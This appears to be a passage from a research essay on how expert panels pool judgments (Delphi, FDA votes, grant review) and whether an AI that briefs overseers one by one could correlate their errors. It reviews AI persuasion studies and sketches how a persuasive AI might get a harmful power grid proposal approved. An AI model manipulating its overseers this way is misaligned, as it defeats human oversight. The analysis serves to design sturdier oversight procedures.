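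Checking such forecasts against history can show whether a panel was right, but not whether the rounds improved its accuracy. Testing that would require scoring both the first-round and final answers, or comparing the panel with another that answered only once. A high hit rate may mean only that the questions were easy. Scoring also takes judgment, because a forecast that some technology will be in "widespread use" by a certain year can turn out partly true. Long-range Delphi surveys may be useful for planning, but their hit rates alone don't show whether Delphi is more accurate than an average.

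The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether people with opposed long-range views could persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, who spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process with incentives for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments that improved other people's accuracy.

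The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group substantially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed weak evidence about the distant future without bias, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views and worry less about being wrong when their mistakes won't be exposed. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

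Some of the short-range questions have since resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The median of participants' forecasts was better than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. Individuals did not beat a rule that nothing would change or one that extended the current trend, and the median did not beat the trend rule either.

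The superforecasters and specialists disagreed about a great deal, but they made some of the same mistakes. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Both groups were also too optimistic about clean technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Any weighted average of those two medians would have been at least $3 too low.

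The scores have not settled the original argument either, because accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to people's views on long-term risk. More questions will resolve in 2030. An overseer's good record of predicting outages a month ahead may likewise be a poor guide to how well they can judge an AI's effects twenty years ahead.

### Panels that nobody was trying to mislead

Almost everyone in these experiments was trying to get the answer right. Graefe and Armstrong's students earned bonuses for accuracy, and the Good Judgment Project's forecasters competed for places on a leader board. The persuasion tournament encouraged participants to sway one another, but they heard from both sides, and the incentives favoured reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Under these favourable conditions, structured rounds usually did better than free discussion, and their gains over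 a plain average were smaller. There is hardly any evidence on panels where one skilled persuader has argued for the same answer to every member. The closest experiments planted false figures, such as Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer's false chart of the panel's own ratings, but involved no argument.

A persuader could interfere with the way Delphi improves accuracy. Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment confirmed Dalkey's finding that the holdouts, who change their estimates least, tend to be the more accurate panelists. But some researchers suspect that people stand firm because they are confident, not because they know more. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer found that confident panelists changed less, while Rowe and Wright found no such link. If confidence does matter, an AI that makes some overseers sure of a wrong estimate could make them the holdouts, and the rounds would then pull the panel towards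 that estimate.

Even if the best judge holds firm, feedback may not improve the group's estimate much. After the AI has spoken to the five power grid overseers, they estimate 30, 40, 52, 65 and 85 hours of outages, when the true figure is 100. Suppose the facilitator circulates the median, 52, and the overseer at 85 refuses to move while the others move halfway to the median. The estimates become 41, 46, 52, 58.5 and 85. The median is unchanged and the mean rises from 54.4 to 56.5, still far below the 75 hours at which the overseers would reject the proposal. If the holdout can explain what is wrong with the AI's figures, her reasons may sway the others more than her estimate does, but they will see her as one anonymous dissenter from an argument they have already accepted.

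## Policy and expert panels: what separate judgment changed in practice

Many expert panels never find out whether they were right, as forecasters usually do. If a committee advises against a drug and the drug stays off the market, nobody learns how patients would have fared on it. Researchers who study such panels have therefore mostly measured whether members agree and whether a second panel would reach the same verdict. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an unusually good case to study because it changed how its advisers vote and publishes transcripts of their meetings.

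### The FDA stops voting in turn

When a new drug or medical device is especially hard to judge, the FDA can call in an advisory committee of outside experts, typically about eleven. At a meeting that usually lasts a day, the company and FDA staff present their analyses. The members question them, discuss the evidence, and vote yes, no or abstain on questions the FDA has set. The FDA doesn't have to follow the votes, but it is more likely to when they are unanimous. Chan and Markou report in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* that the FDA followed about 82 percent of majority recommendations and 97 percent of unanimous ones.

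Until the end of July 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, and could comment as they voted. At a 2003 meeting on the lung drug Ariflo, one member thought the right answer was no but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", and the vote was unanimous (Urfalino and Costa, 2010, *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*).

The FDA worried about this kind of influence. Its draft guidance, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2007), cites the risk of "momentum", in which early votes sway later ones, perhaps without the voters noticing. The FDA also faced political pressure. Merck had withdrawn the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, and critics suspected that conformity on the committees favoured drug companies.

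Under the new rules, all members vote at the same time, at first by a show of hands and later by pressing a button. Each member then states their vote for the record and can explain it. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion. An oversight panel could copy this arrangement, which hides votes only until everyone has voted and so keeps each member answerable for the result.

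The FDA's reform separated members' votes but did not add a sealed first judgment. Members still discuss the product for hours before voting and never record an opinion beforehand.

### How much copying was there?

Three research teams, including the two already mentioned, counted unanimous votes before and after the change. The third team's paper, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021), covers 10,466 individual votes on drug questions.

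| Research team | Questions voted on | Unanimous, voting in turn | Unanimous, voting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 121 | 45% | 36% |
| Newham and Midjord | 813 | 48% | 29% |
| Chan and Markou | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |

The drop in unanimity that Urfalino and Costa found is small enough to be due to chance, but the larger samples leave little doubt that unanimity became less common. They also found that the share of questions on which at least three quarters of members agreed hardly changed, from 69 to 71 percent. They concluded that most of the earlier agreement was genuine and that a few members had been joining majorities that would have existed anyway.

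Newham and Midjord estimated how many votes were copied, meaning that earlier votes had led a member to vote against his or her own assessment. They could not see this directly in a transcript, so they fitted a statistical model to the votes. The simultaneous votes helped them estimate how members judged without seeing each other's choices, and they used the sequence of answers in the older votes to estimate how far members had followed those before them.

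By their estimate, about half the members took earlier votes into account, but only about 9 percent of votes cast in turn were copied. Copying was much less common because earlier votes often agreed with what the member already thought. On a committee of eleven, 9 percent is about one vote per question. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to heed earlier votes (55 percent versus 38 percent), so a sealed ballot may be most useful for an overseer brought in for a single decision.

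Copying does not fully explain the old votes. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on the FDA's circulatory devices panel from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. If they had mainly been copying their colleagues, they should have been in the majority more often.

Voting aloud also made it less clear what people were voting for. In 2005, a committee voted 17 to 15 in favour of letting Vioxx back on the market. Urfalino and Costa point out that four of the 17 said yes with conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without those four, the count would have been 13 to 15. At a 2006 meeting on the painkiller Celebrex, four members who considered the drug safe only for short-term use were counted as voting yes. A fifth member asked to vote separately on short-term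 and long-term use, was told to answer yes or no, and voted no.

After FDA advisory committees ended oral voting, members could no longer attach conditions to a vote as they cast it, and abstentions rose from 0.5 to 4.1 percent. Urfalino and Costa's *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015) concludes that people have underestimated the effect of this change. If one overseer approves the AI's proposal for six months and another approves it permanently, the facilitator shouldn't add their votes together.

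### A sealed vote can improve the discussion before it

Chan and Markou explain most of the fall in unanimity differently. Members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons at the end have less need to question each other beforehand. When everyone votes at once, the discussion is the last chance to learn what the others know.

To test this, they used software that maps words as points in space, placing those with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely each meeting's words were spread. Discussions covered a wider range of topics after the change. Members also spoke for more equal amounts of time, and the share of questions that named another committee member rose from 8.0 to 9.9 percent. The wider discussion statistically accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect of the voting rule was not significant.

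This conflicts with the view that members had just been copying, but neither account is complete. Newham and Midjord's model has no discussion stage, so they may have attributed to copying some of what changed in the debates. Chan and Markou had no comparison group of committees that kept the old rules, so they could have mistaken anything else that broadened meetings after 2007 for an effect of the change in voting. They also treat all committees as switching in August 2007, whereas Gibbs and Gibbs (2018), in *Blind Voting and PMA Advisory Panels*, date the change for panels on new medical devices to 2010. If the 2010 date is right, Chan and Markou counted some device meetings in the wrong period.

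Even so, their explanation is plausible and useful to a panel that wants its members to argue. Overseers who know they will have to vote without seeing anyone else's vote have a reason to ask the maintenance engineer about winter storms beforehand.

### Did the recommendations become more accurate?

Chan and Markou also looked at what happened to 215 drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA approved. Companies or regulators withdrew or discontinued some of these drugs for safety or effectiveness reasons, including 6 of the 70 (8.6 percent) recommended when members voted in turn and 5 of the 145 (3.4 percent) recommended later, when they voted simultaneously. A summary by Goizueta Business School, *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, quotes Chan as saying that simultaneous decisions are "more than twice as effective". Eleven withdrawals are too few to support that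 claim, because even if the voting rule made no difference, at least six of the eleven would fall in the earlier group about one time in ten.

The evidence on boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety labels, is stronger. Among drugs approved without one, 14 of the 43 from the old voting rule's period later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 from the new rule's period. The earlier drugs had been on sale longer, so problems had more time to appear. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, the fall in new boxed warnings was still significant, but the fall in withdrawals was not.

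Boxed warnings from the start also became more common, rising from 39 percent of drugs in the earlier period to 53 percent in the later one. The committees may have become better at spotting dangers, or the FDA may have become quicker to issue warnings after Vioxx, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also cover only one kind of mistake, because good drugs that a committee wrongly opposed seldom reached the market.

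### Everyone still hears the same presentation

Simultaneous voting stops members from copying one another's votes, but they all still receive the same briefing material and listen to the same company.

The Lap-Band, a weight-loss device, shows how that shared evidence can be flawed. The trials presented to the committee followed patients for two years and showed lasting weight loss, but complications often appeared only after about ten. No voting rule could have given the committee the missing long-term data. Some members did warn that two years was too short, which an expert can do without having any data of his or her own.

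A shared error can also mislead researchers who study the votes. Newham and Midjord estimate that a member's own assessment is wrong 20 percent of the time, which happens to be the rate assumed for the power grid overseers. But they infer the quality of members' information partly from how often members agree. If a persuasive presentation misled a whole committee, its members would agree more, and the model could rate them as better informed. Newham and Midjord's finding that simultaneous voting improves accuracy comes from this model, not from the drugs' later history.

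Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, assume the opposite. In their model of committee meetings from 2007 to 2020, members have no private information, and everyone learns from the presenters' answers to questions. They estimate that cutting this questioning short would generally make recommendations much less accurate. A shared source can therefore be very useful to a panel that questions it well.

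The FDA's arrangement has two advantages over an AI that briefs overseers one by one, and neither comes from the way members vote. The company answers each question in front of the whole committee, so it cannot tell members different things. FDA staff also present their own analysis, which members can compare with the company's.

Good information does not guarantee good recommendations. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that the expected chance of a correct recommendation was above 80 percent for seven of fifteen committees and below 50 percent for four. They attribute the four low scores almost entirely to members' preferences, meaning how members weigh the harm of approving a bad product against the harm of rejecting a good one. Each of the four did very well on one kind of product, either good or bad, and badly on the other.

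### Medical panels given the same questions

Doctors often have to choose treatments for patients whom clinical trials did not cover. In the 1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a procedure for such cases, now called the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. It combines private ratings with a meeting, much as a nominal group does:

1. Around nine experts receive a review of the research and a long list of patient descriptions. Working alone, each rates how appropriate a treatment would be for each patient, from 1 to 9.
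2. At a meeting, each expert sees his or her own ratings beside the anonymous ratings of the others. A moderator leads a discussion, concentrating on disagreements.
3. The experts rate every case again in private. A median of 7 to 9 makes the treatment appropriate and a median of 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate, unless the ratings are too divided. The rest count as uncertain.

The experts don't have to agree. An oversight panel could adopt this rule so that a proposal with three enthusiastic supporters and two firm opponents goes back for more work.

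Shekelle and colleagues (1998) tested whether different panels would reach the same verdicts. They set up three nine-member panels for operations to restore blood flow to the heart and three for hysterectomy, choosing members at random from experts nominated by medical societies. In 94 to 96 percent of cases, any two heart panels agreed on whether surgery was inappropriate. For hysterectomy, agreement ranged from 70 to 88 percent.

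The heart panels' agreement looks better than it is because they called surgery inappropriate in relatively few cases, so they would often have agreed by chance. The three panels scored only 0.52 on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. When the researchers applied each panel's verdicts to real patients, the share of operations judged inappropriate could double depending on the panel.

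Raine and colleagues (2004) ran an experiment in which sixteen nominal groups rated psychological treatments and antidepressants for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. Some groups contained only family doctors, while others also included mental health specialists. Only some groups received a review of the research. Those that did made judgments more consistent with the research, so a shared document can move separate panels in the same direction. That is desirable when the document is sound, but a misleading briefing from an AI could have the same effect.

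Hutchings and colleagues (2006) compared nominal groups with Delphi panels on the same questions. The nominal groups came closer to agreement and gave more insight into why people differed, while the Delphi panels were larger and gave more reliable results. Hutchings and colleagues suggested combining the two, but their comparison could not show which procedure was better for patients.

The choice of members also affects the verdict. Kahan and colleagues (1996) found that doctors who performed a procedure rated it appropriate more often than primary care doctors did. Private ratings prevent a surgeon from pressuring a family doctor, but a panel of nine surgeons who never meet may still favour surgery. On the power grid, five overseers from the finance department could likewise all give too much weight to the money saved.

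### Grant reviewers before and after discussion

Research funders often ask reviewers to score proposals privately before a panel discusses them. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) used this procedure to test whether discussion makes panels more consistent. They randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels, and both panels assessed the same 65 medical proposals on a six-point scale.

After discussion, the two panels' scores differed by at least two points on 26 percent of proposals. When the researchers instead averaged each panel's two private scores, the panels differed by that much on 14 percent. Agreement was low either way, with a kappa of 0.23. By these measures, the funder could have skipped the meetings without making the scores less consistent.

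Pier and colleagues (2018) found even less consistency among individuals. In their study, 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and showed no agreement about which were better. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the differences in quality may have been small. In an earlier paper from the same project, Pier and colleagues (2017) compared scores before and after discussion in four panels. Members of each panel agreed more after discussion, but the panels agreed less with one another.

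The same pattern appeared in the Buenos Aires experiment, but it helped there because Navajas and colleagues averaged across several groups. A grant applicant usually faces only one panel. A funder watching only that panel will see its members converge, but not that another panel is moving towards a different score.

### What agreement can and cannot reveal

Agreement and repeatability are the usual measures because researchers can calculate them immediately. Measuring accuracy requires an outcome to compare judgments with, which may never exist for an unfunded proposal or an untried treatment. Even when the outcome is known, it may be hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck.

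Testing repeatability can still expose errors. If two panels give opposite verdicts on whether an operation is inappropriate, and there is a right answer, one of them must be wrong. The two hysterectomy panels disagreed on 30 percent of cases, so their average error rate was at least 15 percent. Agreement between panels doesn't set an upper limit on their error rate, because two panels that agree on every case could both be wrong every time.

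High repeatability is even less reassuring when the same AI tries to persuade every panel. A second power grid panel that heard the AI's argument might repeat the first panel's four-to-one vote, and an auditor who measured only repeatability would then give the procedure an excellent score.

Recent standards for Delphi studies deal mainly with disclosure. ACCORD, a 2024 checklist from Gattrell and colleagues, lists 35 items to report about consensus exercises in medicine. These include how the organisers chose the panelists, what evidence and feedback the panelists received, how the organisers defined consensus, and what part the funders played. Niederberger and colleagues published DELPHISTAR, a similar set of recommendations for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences, also in 2024.

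Diamond and colleagues (2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that 98 set out to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. Organisers should set the threshold for consensus before they see the answers, because otherwise they can choose one that makes almost any result count as agreement.

An oversight panel that followed such a standard would have to disclose that all five members got their evidence from the AI whose proposal they were judging. A reader could then give their agreement less weight, but the panel could comply with every item in the standard and still approve a harmful proposal.

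## How far, and how uniformly, does an AI move people it addresses one by one?

An AI can mislead a panel only if it moves most members a long way in the same direction. If it lowered every overseer's outage estimate by five hours, few votes would change. If it lowered two estimates by 40 hours and raised two others by 40, the panel's mean would stay the same. The average shift misleads the panel because pooling the members' answers cannot cancel it. Experiments on AI persuasion test people one at a time and mostly report averages, so they are more informative about panels than they seem.

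### One conversation on a set subject

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a chat on a neutral subject.

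| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion-level debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters competed under favourable conditions, since they picked the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity.

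A gap of a few points can matter a good deal to a vote. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different kinds of human persuader. If five overseers all started out opposed and changed sides independently at these rates, the AI would win over at least three of them 46 percent of the time, and a human persuader would do so 9 to 22 percent of the time.

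The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

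Across the different persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). An overseer who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check many of them before forming an opinion.

Telling models to supply information may not make all of them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people, and their results differed from earlier findings that this instruction increases persuasion. Taken together, the models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

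When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A decline over months does little to protect a panel that votes the same week its members talk to the AI.

### Eight weeks of passing remarks

The effect was much smaller when the AI had to wait for a suitable moment to argue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive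 conversation on the subject.

The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. If answers about a payment of $1,500 a month are counted as votes, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The stealth treatment shifted it by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

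Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered it, even though Velez and colleagues added features to steer people towards economic topics. Rarity doesn't explain everything, because the people whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and moved no further. The remarks naming the policy were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in the stealth group, compared with 212 in the open group.

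The open conversation is much closer to an overseer's position, because an overseer has to hear the case for a proposal, usually at length, and the AI can raise the subject openly. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world, and *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) warns that real influence may be harder to achieve. These doubts apply best to campaigns, which have to win people's attention first, whereas an oversight procedure guarantees the AI an attentive audience.

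Knowing that an AI is steering them toward a particular answer also does little to protect people from its influence. Participants in the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more biased and more intent on persuading them than a chatbot that discussed autumn, but it still shifted their views.

The stealth design resembles the months of routine work that an overseer may do with an AI before the AI makes a proposal. The AI could mention the cost of inspections in passing while drafting rosters. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that such remarks would have little effect, although a maintenance engineer's work would give the AI many more chances to make them than a voter's trip planning would.

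Overseers also differ from the participants in both experiments, who were not responsible for a decision and mostly lacked professional knowledge of the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was still substantial among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

### Arguing for false conclusions

Most policy opinions are neither true nor false, so these experiments can't show whether it is harder to persuade people of a false conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments false.

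In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be chance. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and was about as persuasive, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. On average, then, arguing for the truth gave the AI no advantage.

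The averages don't show how many people moved a long way. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. The AI persuaded many people that a false theory might have some truth to it, but it was better at getting people to abandon one. An overseer who was already close to approving may need only a small shift to approve.

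Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. An overseer's good impression of a briefing is therefore weak evidence that the briefing was sound.

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so, and often argued against it. But true statements can also mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. The AI's case against power grid inspections could mislead in this way, since every fault in the log might be real and the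 only error might be blaming the inspectors.

In a fourth experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists instructions to mislead. This protects overseers from people who give such instructions, but not from the model's own mistakes.

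Correction worked well after the first experiment, when a second AI conversation told the misled participants what had happened and rebutted each false claim. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is the most encouraging result for oversight in these experiments, since it suggests that people don't cling to what an AI has talked them into. However, the researchers had arranged the deception and could say so immediately. A panel has to discover that the AI was wrong before anyone can correct it, and a correction that arrives after the inspections have stopped may be too late.

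### People argue less with an AI

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants didn't know whether they were facing an AI. Overseers do know, and this may lower their resistance further. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

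Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see an AI's views as fixed, so arguing with it seems a waste of effort. Arguing back strengthens a person's original view, because each reply requires another reason for it. People who don't argue back are therefore easier to persuade.

Three changes to the experiment support this account. The AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, and also when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when the AI sent a one-way message. An overseer who can send a proposal back for revision has more reason to argue than these participants did, but one who can only vote yes or no may just listen.

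People may also resist an AI's message less because of what they assume about AI. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found that people are more open to an opposing message when told it comes from an AI, which they consider better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The assumption that the AI is less intent on persuading would often be false on an oversight panel.

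Overseers who push back may get more persuasion in return. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of management consultants who used a language model to recommend business decisions. When they tried to check its output, it responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes with large amounts of data they hadn't asked for. As professionals checking an AI's advice, these consultants resemble overseers more than voters or conspiracy theorists do. If five overseers each raised a different doubt, they could all receive large amounts of material supporting the same conclusion.

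### Some people move further than others

None of these experiments can measure exactly how far an AI moved a particular person, because nobody can both hear its case and not hear it, so researchers can only compare groups. Costello and colleagues did this most thoroughly, using machine learning to predict each participant's susceptibility from characteristics such as age, education and trust in AI. In the least movable quarter of participants, belief in a theory was 17.5 points higher after the AI argued for it than after the AI argued against it. In the most movable quarter, the difference was 39.1 points.

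People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users and, to a lesser extent, educated people moved less. Political views, age and race made no reliable difference, so drawing a panel from different parties or generations would give it little protection. Mixing people who trust AI with people who don't might help more. Overseers probably use AI often, which should make them harder to move.

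An AI's effect can also depend on a person's starting opinion. Velez and colleagues' open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. Stanford University (2025) reports that AI-written policy messages had their strongest effects on people who already agreed with them. If that held for a panel, the AI would mostly strengthen the views of members who already agreed with it.

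A twofold difference in susceptibility sounds large, but it does little to protect a panel as long as everyone moves the same way. Suppose that people's own errors are unrelated and have standard deviation *s*. An AI pushes estimates too high on half the questions and too low on the other half, by an average of *m* points, and individual pushes vary around that average with standard deviation *t*. The correlation between two people's errors is then

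*m*² / (*m*² + *t*² + *s*²)

Costello and colleagues' first experiment allows a rough estimate of the correlation between people's errors. The average push towards a theory was 13.6 points, and participants' opinions beforehand had a standard deviation of about 11.4. If we treat those differences of opinion as errors, which is a stretch, and assume everyone moved equally, the correlation would be 0.59. The gap between the most and least movable quarters implies that *t*, the standard deviation of the push across people, is about 4 points, which lowers the correlation only to 0.56. Even if *t* were 10 points, so that about one person in eleven moved the wrong way, the correlation would still be 0.45.

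The variety of opinion before the AI speaks matters more. Velez and colleagues' open conversation moved people by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as far as the others, but participants' opinions on basic income varied so much that the formula gives a correlation of only 0.11. At that correlation, the formula for the effective number of judgments makes a panel of five equivalent to about 3.4 independent judges, compared with only 1.5 at a correlation of 0.56. An AI's argument is therefore more dangerous to a panel of like-minded colleagues, whose estimates are already close together.

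These calculations assume that the AI misleads people on every question. If it misled them on one question in ten and had no effect on the rest, the correlation in the conspiracy example would fall from 0.56 to about 0.12. As in the earlier voting example, that low figure would be deceptive, because the shared errors would all fall on the same few questions.

The invented figures for the power grid look somewhat pessimistic. Halving the five estimates lowered their mean by 54 hours, or 1.4 standard deviations, which is more than a typical experiment has found. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would take only 14 hours off each estimate, and two overseers would approve instead of four. But in a separate survey experiment by Velez and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 moved people by 0.82 standard deviations. A shift that large would take 31 hours off each estimate, and the proposal would pass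 by three votes to two.

### Different AIs that make the same mistakes

Giving each overseer a different AI adviser, to avoid a shared persuader, would help only if the advisers made different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

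Part of this correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50 percent would make the same error on every question, so their errors would be perfectly correlated. Spiro notes that studies of human forecasters typically find correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is fair only if those studies measured error the same way.

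Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts before and after the launch. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the truth, as expected when news accumulates. After allowing for that, he found no detectable influence from the models. For every 10 points of difference between the models' forecast and the crowd's, the crowd moved an extra 0.23 points towards the models' forecast, and the true figure could plausibly lie between −0.27 and 0.73.

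This is weak evidence of safety. Spiro's test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed, and he estimates he would have needed about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are unlikely to defer to AI, because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models he tested. The later forecasts date from shortly after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and none of those models existed. No AI was arguing a case to these forecasters, so the result has little bearing on what happens when one does.

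Spiro also compared the kinds of question on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT, the human pattern closely resembled the models', but afterwards the resemblance disappeared. There were only five categories of question, so the change could easily be chance. Spiro takes the earlier resemblance to mean that the models learned human biases from their training data. If he is right, an AI's mistaken argument may appeal to overseers because they were already inclined to make the same mistake.

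AI judges have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the audit that Sasahara and colleagues cited, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8 percent. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

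All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and the three pairs of models with the most correlated errors each combined models from two companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *JuryProbe* (2026) builds on Kohli's work by examining cases in which AI judges all miss the same corrupted fact.

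Human panels did better on the same material. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of sentences. These estimates are somewhat high because Kohli scored people against their own majority, so any misreading that most of them shared counted as correct. Even so, they imply a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between two people's errors. No AI had tried to persuade these readers, so overseers should expect their errors to overlap a little even before an AI says anything.

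### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No known study has had one AI argue its case to each member of a panel separately and then measured how correlated the members' errors were. The persuasion experiments measured average shifts in opinion, mostly on questions without a right answer. Spiro and Kohli measured correlated errors, but among models that nobody was trying to persuade. Carro and colleagues came closer in the condition where a single AI argued for an assigned answer, because participants judged claims that were true or false.

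A direct test would need many questions with known answers. On each question, the AI would argue privately to several people for an answer that researchers had picked at random, right or wrong. Other people would answer the same questions without hearing the AI. If errors were much more correlated among those who heard the AI, it would have made their judgments less independent, and the difference between the groups would show by how much. The AI could also use one script for some participants and tailor its arguments to others, to test whether tailoring makes people's errors more or less alike.

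Time may be one obstacle. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled only after about 200 items. Discussing 200 questions with an AI, at 14 minutes a conversation, would take a person about 47 hours. Researchers could avoid this by giving each of several hundred people a few of the questions and measuring how much the average error varied between questions. Researchers already recruit people on that scale for the persuasion experiments.

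## Can the procedures be changed to break the shared influence?

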